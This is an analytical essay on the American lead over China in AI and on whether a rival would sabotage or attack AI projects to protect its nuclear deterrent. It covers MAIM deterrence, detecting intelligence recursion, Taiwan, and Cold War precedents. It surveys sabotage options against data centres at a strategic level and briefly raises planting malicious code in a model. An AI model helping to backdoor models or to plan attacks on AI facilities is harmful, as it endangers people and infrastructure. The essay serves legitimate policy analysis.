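The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. On that index, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measures make the lead look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so this gap gives a hint of how far behind China is. But the comparison is between open and closed models rather than between countries, and a Chinese company could be keeping a better model private.

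The same lead can look small as a percentage difference in scores and large in months, or the reverse, because the time needed to close it depends on the pace of progress. A rival might close even a large gap in scores within weeks if progress is fast.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that even a gap measured in months depends on the method. Companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in December, and the best American models scored 148 in April and 152 in August. China is eight months behind if compared with the April model and four months behind if compared with the August one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 in June, which makes the gap six months. All three answers are defensible, and a Chinese official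 could choose the one that suited his argument.

Public tests also don't cover models that companies use only internally. China might know less about those models than about released ones, though it might know more if it has good spies.

### From a better model to military power

A seven-month lead in AI models may not put a country's armed forces seven months ahead. Horowitz says leadership in technology is less than half of what armed forces need, because they also need plans and methods for using it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

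Suppose the United States develops a useful military model seven months before China. If the American armed forces take four years to put it to use and the Chinese take three, China will have a working system five months earlier. Slow adoption in China could instead turn a short American lead in models into a long one on the battlefield, and nobody can predict either outcome from benchmark scores.

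Computing power matters too. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with more chips might still respond more slowly if those chips were spread among private companies.

Spying and copying shrink the lead. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the leading companies are far from able to stop a sophisticated government from stealing their models. He expects other countries to stay close behind, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running what they obtain. American export controls are supposed to enforce that limit. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research told the German broadcaster DW that the controls have made it harder for China to produce chips cheaply and at scale. But many advanced chips still reach China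 through the grey market, and Chinese companies can rent computing power from cloud services abroad.

Theft affects what each side believes about the lead as well as the lead itself. If China secretly copies an American model, it knows that the gap has narrowed, but the United States may not. The United States could then act with more confidence than its real lead justifies.

A lead in models could also matter more than these delays suggest. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's pace. Seven months of research at that speed would equal nearly six years at today's. The United States would still have to build and deploy the sensors, but a Chinese planner might be alarmed long before it did.

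### What Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence

Chinese leaders regard AI as important. In January 2026 President Xi Jinping called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he wanted a "symphony of global cooperation" on AI (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). Neither remark shows whether he expects superintelligence or fears that it could defeat China's nuclear weapons.

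Many observers think Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an AGI race misleading and describes China's goal as long-term development. The American think tank AEI found that most delegates at one year's "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body, saw AGI as distant, though some delegates had called for an all-out effort the year before. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst.

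China might also be following the United States on purpose. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* reported that Tang Jie of Tsinghua University recommended being a "fast follower" in an article for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. China would let American companies make the expensive breakthroughs, then copy them and build applications more cheaply. Mueller points out that attacking American AI would make little sense under this strategy, because it would destroy what China hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

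Following fast is a less reassuring strategy if a small lead can become decisive. A fast follower needs something to copy and enough time to catch up. Much better American security, or AI that improved itself within weeks, could deprive it of both.

Others see more ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party-state now considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) attainable and necessary. It cites state-funded computing centres and research programmes, as well as statements by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. An essay reproduced on Personal Learnings adds that Wu spoke of AI repeatedly improving itself, and that the founder of MiniMax, another AI company, was invited to meet the Chinese premier.

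This evidence is thin because it consists mostly of speeches, articles and company presentations, which reveal little about what Xi and his generals discuss in private. Wu, like American executives, has a reason to impress investors. A government that feared an American breakthrough might hide its fear to avoid looking weak or to keep a plan for sabotage secret. The sources are therefore consistent with a leadership that finds superintelligence far-fetched or one that privately worries about it.

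Even if Chinese planners dismiss the idea of superintelligence, they could still fear for their deterrent and object strongly to American software that finds truck-mounted missiles. The worry that Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 was about better sensors and targeting.

### Whether disbelief protects the leader

As long as Beijing doubts that AI could end mutual vulnerability, it has little reason to attack to prevent that. But this doubt may not last until an American lead is secure, because opinions about AI can change suddenly. Before January 2025, many Americans believed that China could only copy AI breakthroughs. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that policymakers and business commentators called a "Sputnik moment", although its technical advances were overstated, according to American Affairs. The model alarmed Americans even though it did not take the lead on Epoch's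 index. China might react at least as strongly to a much larger American advance.

Jack Shanahan, a former American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another of their interviewees thought officials had enough information but did not feel in their gut that it was true. A striking demonstration could change that much faster than another report, even if it showed nothing that threatened nuclear weapons.

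American companies are the most likely source of such a shock. Mueller notes that they have strong incentives to promise investors dramatic results, and that the US government has much less influence on what people expect of AGI. Chinese officials might ignore a true claim if they have learned to discount these promises, or believe a false one if they have just been badly surprised.

China's options would depend on when its leaders became alarmed. If they became worried five years before they expected to lose their deterrent, they would have time to strengthen their nuclear forces. If they became worried only weeks before, they could do little except turn to sabotage, make threats, attack or give in. China's disbelief would protect the United States throughout if AI never threatened China's deterrent and China never came to think that it did. Otherwise, each year of disbelief would leave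 China less time to take slower and safer precautions.

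## What a rival could do to stop the leader

If Chinese leaders decided that American AI threatened their nuclear deterrent, they could try to close the gap in AI, strengthen their nuclear forces, sabotage the American programme in secret, attack it openly, or put pressure on the United States elsewhere, most obviously over Taiwan. Nobody has measured how well any of these would work, so a comparison can only be rough.

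| Option | Likely effect | Would the leader know who did it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up or stealing models | Narrows the lead if the rival has enough chips | Often not, in the case of theft | Low |
| Enlarging or hiding the nuclear arsenal | Preserves retaliation but leaves the AI lead as it was | Yes, once it noticed the build-up | Low at first, though it may feed an arms race |
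| Covert sabotage | Probably a delay of weeks or months | Perhaps not | Moderate and hard to predict |
| Open attack on data centres | A longer delay if it reached enough of them | Yes | Very high |
| Pressure elsewhere | Slow, but could cut off new chips or win concessions | Usually | Fairly low for sanctions, very high for an attack on Taiwan |

### Catching up and building more weapons

Theft may be the quickest way to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, agree with Brundage that China could very probably steal a leading American model. In a later review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney adds that China might still have too few chips to keep up. If AI systems were doing the research, a country with a fifth of the chips could run only about a fifth as many of them, however good each one was.

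A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, said theft is arguably sabotage because it shrinks the leader's advantage. It is a mild form, since it does not damage the leader's programme.

A rival could build more nuclear weapons, which might stop the leader from using its AI lead to escape MAD, though they would not shrink the lead itself. Suppose the United States could destroy 95 per cent of China's warheads before launch and intercept 90 per cent of the rest. If China had 600 warheads, three would get through, and if it had 1,200, six would. The United States could cancel that gain by destroying 97.5 per cent before launch, so China would need to hide its weapons better as well as build more, and both take years. Extra warheads would also do little against American drones or cyberweapons that did not threaten China's survival.

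### Covert sabotage and open attack

A rival could attack the programme itself in several ways, which IAPS ranks from cyberattacks on data centres, through untraceable physical sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear attack. IAPS expects China to be far less willing to use the most extreme of these methods than the least extreme.

Governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking, whereas a missile strike on an American data centre would be far outside current practice. Secrecy also helps both governments avoid a confrontation, because American officials would find it hard to justify bombing China over a fire that might have been an accident.

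An open attack could do more damage but would give up that protection. Because AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, the United States might mistake a limited strike on them for the start of a larger war. The most extreme method on the IAPS list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics over a huge area and might set AI back by years. It would also be a nuclear attack on a country that could still retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

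### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI has little reason to make one, because it would spend heavily on a project that others would cripple before it was finished.

The deterrence argument requires sabotage to be fairly easy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons to think it is. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, kept in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Most AI companies have lax security. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the AI race.

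MAIM takes its name from MAD but does not rely on retaliation. A country acts before its rival has a superintelligence, so it must be able to reach the rival's project but does not need forces that can survive an attack. The leader mainly risks the failure of its project, whereas an attacker under MAD risks losing far more than it could gain. MAIM also needs to last for a much shorter time than MAD, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

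Supporters of deterrence by sabotage don't expect it to be stable without help. They want governments to discuss which AI projects would be intolerable, and to respond with mild sabotage first so that the other side has a chance to stop. They advise against fortifying AI projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists two more of their conditions. Each side must be able to observe the other's progress, and data centres must be in rural areas, where an attack need not kill civilians. In time, inspections and checks on the location of chips could replace some of the spying on rivals' progress.

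The argument mixes a prediction that China would sabotage American AI with a recommendation that the United States make such sabotage easier. A person could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation foolish. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurred the two, and they test only the prediction.

### Where to draw the line

AI progress gives a rival no trigger for action as clear as a hundred incoming missiles. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leader to benefit from "salami slicing", advancing in steps too small to justify a response. If AI did half of an American company's research this year, 70 per cent next year and 90 per cent the year after, China would have to decide which step was worth risking a war over.

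Hendrycks has proposed drawing a line at an "intelligence recursion", which he would treat as intolerable. In it, thousands of AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, each generation designing the next. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replies in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as a rival could possibly react. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also useful for AI research, so a company could cross the line by giving an existing system a new job. If the recursion then took days or weeks, nobody could detect it and respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the recursion taking months to years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier lines.

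Abecassis finds the appeal to inspections circular. The rival is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it cannot make a precise threat until it can see its target. He thinks it would instead have to threaten things that have little to do with dangerous AI, which begins to look like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", but no rival seems willing to test the threshold. IAPS gives a similar example, Russian aircraft flying near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its aircraft would never be shot down.

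These examples show that a vague threat can work, but in both the defender can see the blackout or the aircraft. China might not see an American company hand its research over to AI. According to AI Frontiers, even a good count of chips and data centres probably would not predict how capable the resulting systems will be. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but they also claim that MAIM would make the race more stable, which it can do only if the rival can tell when to act.

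### How much sabotage could achieve

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last undamaged copy. Destroying the hardware would be hard because different companies run different machines in different places, and an operator who spotted an attack could switch off the power. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

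Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. IAPS replies that computing power is currently very concentrated, and that protecting it would take long enough for China to catch up. Each may be right about a different period. An attacker in the near future would face a few large, poorly protected sites, while one a decade from now might face many more sites with better protection.

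A delay can still help a rival a great deal. Suppose an American project needs 24 months of work, and China successfully sabotages it once a year, setting it back three months each time. The project then makes nine months of progress a year and takes 32 months. To stop the project altogether, each attack would have to set it back by the full time until the next one.

Whether an eight-month delay is enough depends on how far behind the saboteur is. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so China might use the delay to catch up. Russia is years behind, so the same delay would postpone its problem without letting it catch up. But China would lose its gain if the United States slowed Chinese AI by the same amount in return.

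Sabotage might also work by spreading doubt. IAPS suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Even if the model passed every test, it might be useless for a disarming strike, because no president would want to risk it failing during the attack.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Persuading a country to give up its AI programme by threatening sabotage is harder than carrying out the sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses much the same thing whether it gives up its programme or has it sabotaged, so it may prefer to continue and hope that sabotage won't stop it.

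To illustrate the objection, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, sabotage would waste the 10 it had invested, and stopping is worth nothing. If $s$ is the chance that the project survives, continuing is worth $100s - 10(1-s)$, which is positive whenever $s$ is above 1/11. Sabotage would therefore have to be more than 90 per cent reliable to deter the leader. If the rival could add a punishment of 40 to the loss from sabotage, the leader would gain by continuing only if the project had more than a one-in-three chance of surviving.

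Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms whoever takes it even if it succeeds. Abecassis notes that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation. But if sabotage only causes delay, MAIM would have to rely on punishing the leader by attacking things unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous. He concedes that a cautious government might stop anyway if it thought it would probably lose a huge investment.

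Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even against a government determined to have superintelligence. If rivals single out intelligence recursion for sabotage, the leader has a reason to choose slower and safer methods. It would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. And if it kept going after several warnings, its rivals would know what it intended. These points are reasonable, but they describe a way to slow and steer a race, which achieves less than preventing one.

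A leader also gives up much less by stopping if its rival stops too. IAPS expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but it thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it were frightened enough to use sabotage. An American president could then slow AI development without appearing to surrender, perhaps by citing the country's own safety worries.

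### Deterring the saboteur

China would have to be willing to carry out its threat, and the United States can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If such threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja think, they could also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

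China might avoid nuclear retaliation by starting with small attacks, since the United States would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons over a corrupted training run. They could also show that China was serious. According to IAPS, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might otherwise assume it was bluffing.

Secrecy creates a further problem for MAIM's supporters. Wildeford and Delaney object that the victim of an AI-assisted attack may not know who was responsible, whereas the source of a nuclear attack is clear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is behind it. But they also want rivals to use early sabotage to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. The leader would have to know that the damage was deliberate and whose line it had crossed, so a rival will struggle to send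 that warning while keeping its sabotage deniable.

Researchers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. Most governments currently see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so American voters would probably demand retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, but that might happen too late to calm the first crisis.

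IAPS estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These estimates, which are one researcher's judgement, together give about a one in four chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

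### When a preventive attack becomes attractive

A RAND study considered preventive attacks on AI more generally. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the pressures that lead states to attack and applied them to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four they consider most important:

- what kind of shift in power the government expects
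- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether conflict with the other country seems inevitable, including harsh demands once it is stronger

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers that the danger will be lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces. He adds that advisers who persuade officials that AI could be immensely powerful may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

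To attack, a government would have to believe both that the other country was about to become strong enough to dominate it and that it could bomb that country's most valuable project without starting a general war. These beliefs are hard to reconcile. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who held both "might roll the iron dice".

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. That is compatible with the 60 per cent estimate from IAPS, because a successful hacking campaign alone would count towards it.

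They also consider a preventive attack relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, so the country that already has AGI may be more dangerous than the country trying to stop it. Their four factors may explain this. A country without AGI has to act on a forecast, using weaker tools, against an opponent that is still fully able to retaliate. A country with AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to make an attack more effective and less harmful to itself.

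An American lead might also tempt the United States to attack Chinese data centres before China caught up, a danger that supporters and critics of racing often overlook. If Chinese leaders foresaw this, they could not count on being left alone to follow a few months behind, so they would have another reason to interfere with American AI development early.

### Evidence from exercises and current behaviour

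The direct evidence on whether governments would attack AI facilities is thin. Abecassis reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and companies during a period of rapid AI progress. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. He has not come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges the sample is limited.

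These exercises are better evidence of whether rivals would attack than of what an attack would achieve. The designer decides how much damage an attack does, so a game in which sabotage causes only delay may just reflect the designer's expectations. The players' choices fit the view that rivals would readily use covert sabotage. But the players, like those in the war game that Katzke and Futerman cited, were not risking their own cities.

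Apart from export controls, governments have so far not openly threatened or sabotaged AI projects to stop their progress, and Abecassis asks why. Perhaps no government yet believes that the danger is close enough. Hendrycks and Khoja would add that the lack of open threats or sabotage proves little, because intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. An agency could be ready to attack an AI company even if no political leader has decided to order an attack.

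### Pressure over Taiwan

China could hurt American AI without attacking American territory. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips from the island's factories. China would suffer too, because some of the chips its own companies use come from the same factories.

Cutting off chips from Taiwan would work best early. Suppose an American project needs four times its present computing power, and the United States doubles its supply every year, so the project would have enough in two years. If China cut off new chips after one year, the project would be stuck with half of what it needed until researchers found a way to manage with less or factories elsewhere made up the difference. But if the project already had enough chips, a blockade would barely slow it and might even persuade Americans to finish as quickly as possible. A rival that waited for clear evidence of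 danger would probably act too late for a blockade to work.

The risk of escalation is also very high. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, but China still has to consider the threat of military intervention and severe economic penalties, according to Abecassis, who uses Taiwan as his textbook case of deterrence. An attack on Taiwan to slow American AI could therefore start the war with the United States that China had hoped to avoid by not bombing data centres. Milder pressure, such as sanctions or support for another country's war, would be safer but would disrupt the chip supply less.

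IAPS notes that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less far-fetched if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. China would already have accepted much of the risk that normally deters it, and the data centres would be helping the American war effort. An open attack on AI facilities could therefore be most likely during a war that began for reasons unrelated to AI.

### If sabotage works, and if it fails

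If sabotage works reliably, the United States cannot use an AI lead to escape MAD, because China can always set the project back before it is complete. The lead would still bring wealth and better conventional weapons, but only as far as China would tolerate. War would also become less likely, since a government that can easily remove a threat has little reason to fire missiles at it. Reliable sabotage would therefore undermine the case for racing and much of the case that racing leads to war.

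If sabotage fails, China is worse off than before it tried. It has angered the United States and probably revealed some of its methods, while the American programme continues. It can then attack openly, put pressure on Taiwan or accept American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it had lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

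Experts therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable enough for sabotage to remain an option. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash want data centres dispersed, fortified and duplicated so that an attack is not worth the trouble. Two of MAIM's three critics at RAND, Mazarr and Mueller, have since moved in a similar direction. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a plan based on mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a more resilient AI industry.

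The better advice depends partly on how frightened the rival is, because protection mainly deters a rival that is only mildly worried. Protection is also hard for a rival to interpret. An AI company needs strong security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, but the same security might look to Beijing like preparation for a bid for dominance.

Neither government can know in advance how well sabotage would work. If China relied on it and put off building better-hidden missiles, it might find out that sabotage doesn't work when it no longer had time to build them. A cautious Chinese government would therefore strengthen its nuclear forces early and keep sabotage in reserve. That would probably look like an unprovoked arms build-up to Americans who had no intention of disarming China.

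## What past attempts to escape mutual vulnerability led to

No nuclear power has escaped mutually assured destruction once it was in place. Several have tried, and two considered attacking a rival that was still building its nuclear forces. These episodes produced fear, new weapons and some dangerous crises, but no nuclear war.

### The American monopoly

The closest precedent for facing a rival with superintelligence is the Soviet Union's position from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies in the American project supplied much of the design for the bomb that Soviet scientists tested in 1949. He had no good way to attack the United States, but he kept an army that could threaten Western Europe. The American monopoly did not make him especially cautious, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

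Most talk of a preventive attack came from the country in the lead. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give in. In a 1959 interview he acknowledged that anyone making such a threat must be ready to carry it out.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in "A Wasting Asset" that American officials took preventive war much more seriously between 1945 and 1954 than scholars had assumed. Gentile, who studied military planning in those years, notes that advocates of preventive war were often cryptic because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. *Winged Defiance* (2012) describes a group of top Air Force generals who wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had its own arsenal, against the stated policy of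 Presidents Truman and Eisenhower. In August 1950, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech.

One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union is that it had too few bombs to be sure of winning, with only about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army might then have overrun Western Europe. The first Soviet atomic test three months later ended the American monopoly far sooner than US officials had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. NSC-68, the strategy paper the government drafted in response, rejected preventive war on moral and practical grounds and recommended a large military build-up.

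The United States had about 170 nuclear weapons in 1949 and about 1,700 in 1954. Trachtenberg found that American leaders avoided confrontation in 1950 and 1951, while they felt weak, and became more willing to escalate the Korean War once rearmament had strengthened the country. This fits Powell's argument that a better-protected country will run greater risks. But Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in late 1954. Eisenhower had asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left a ruined and ungoverned country from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

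The theory of preventive war predicts a strong temptation to attack when a country is about to lose such a large advantage. But mutual vulnerability developed slowly after the Soviet test. The Soviet Union needed many more years to build forces that could reliably devastate the United States after being attacked. The United States could keep building in the meantime, so it never faced a single year in which it had to attack or lose its advantage for good.

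### The plans to attack China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s the United States feared that even a few Chinese nuclear bombs might make it dangerous to fight or threaten China, though they would not endanger American nuclear forces. China's leader, Mao Zedong, wanted the bomb partly for that reason. He authorised a full-scale programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan.

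One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. His government considered several ways to prevent it, which Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Kennedy first hoped for help from Moscow, and in July 1963 he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

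In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men that far inland would be shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles. The American military chiefs planned an air attack with conventional bombs, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

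Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a Chinese nuclear bomb would change. He finished a first draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and a shorter version in October, but Kennedy probably never saw the study. Johnson concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. The United States could still devastate China, which could not reach American territory and would probably use its bombs only if it faced a serious attack. Johnson then studied options for attacking China's nuclear facilities. Destroying them might discourage India and Japan from building their own bombs, but it would probably delay China by only four or five years. China could rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

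George Rathjens, an arms-control official, thought Johnson was too relaxed. He argued that losing two or three of their biggest cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to launch an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed. They kept open the options of striking if war broke out for other reasons and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador rebuffed them again. Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate in an election only weeks away. In explaining the decision, Burr and Richelson give most weight to his wish to avoid war with China.

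An attack on China's nuclear plants might well have failed. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought China might never finish. On 15 October, the day before China tested the bomb, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

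There was no panic in most of Asia, and China's bomb may have hastened better relations with the United States. President Nixon thought China's nuclear potential required a new approach.

The case supports the claim that a president may consider an attack before he properly understands the threat. It also shows that officials can persuade a government not to attack. But Robert Johnson's argument depended on the change being small, and would not reassure a country that expected to lose its entire deterrent. The outcome may also have depended on who was president. Kennedy was more alarmed than his successor, and Burr and Richelson say nobody can know what he would have done.

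The Soviet Union later threatened China in much the same way. During border fighting in 1969, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack and put their forces on alert, but they also agreed to border talks. China then built up its nuclear forces. Soviet pressure may have ended the fighting, but it also helped push China to seek better relations with the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival.

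### Star Wars and Soviet fears

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked, yet they kept competing as though this might change. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion of the political scientist Brendan Green's book on the period, calls this a puzzle for scholars who thought mutual vulnerability had made the arms race pointless.

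The American and Soviet governments frightened each other. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how Soviet missile modernisation convinced many Americans that their own missiles were becoming vulnerable. The United States responded with a huge build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Podvig thinks the vulnerability was largely imaginary, because Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to exploit it.

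Soviet commanders had similar fears. According to interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they saw the American missile fields as first-strike weapons and worried that American leaders might one day feel safe enough to do as they liked in Europe. A 1968 Soviet study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by attacking first, which would have given the generals a strong reason for restraint.

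President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, in March 1983. He hoped to develop a shield, partly in space, that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Soviet leaders objected strongly, although some Soviet scientists advised them that they could defeat the shield more cheaply than the Americans could build it. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory, and the talks collapsed. The programme never produced a working shield.

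Historians disagree about how secure the Soviet government felt. In "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017), Green and Austin Long argue from Soviet and Warsaw Pact sources that Soviet leaders doubted whether enough of their forces would survive an American attack. The leaders seem to have worried about American submarine tracking and American plans to attack Soviet command networks, as well as about missile defence. The Soviet Union was developing Perimeter, its semi-automated retaliation system, in these years. If Green and Long are right, a country with thousands of warheads can still doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

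Soviet fears were especially dangerous in 1983. The KGB had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, minutes of flight time from Soviet targets. In September the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a mistake. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians dispute how close this came to war. SDI was only one cause of the tension, since the KGB began its search two years before Reagan announced the program.

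The episode also offers some evidence for seeking a lead. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START I, the arms treaty the superpowers signed in 1991, was more an American victory than a compromise. American negotiators used their own definition of "strategic stability" to tip the nuclear balance against Moscow. An advantage far too small to end mutual vulnerability may therefore have helped the United States in peacetime. But the Soviet Union was in economic and political crisis by then, so it's hard to know how much American weapons contributed to the outcome.

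### American primacy and Russia's new weapons

In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement that had strictly limited missile defences. President George W. Bush wanted protection from smaller states such as North Korea. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

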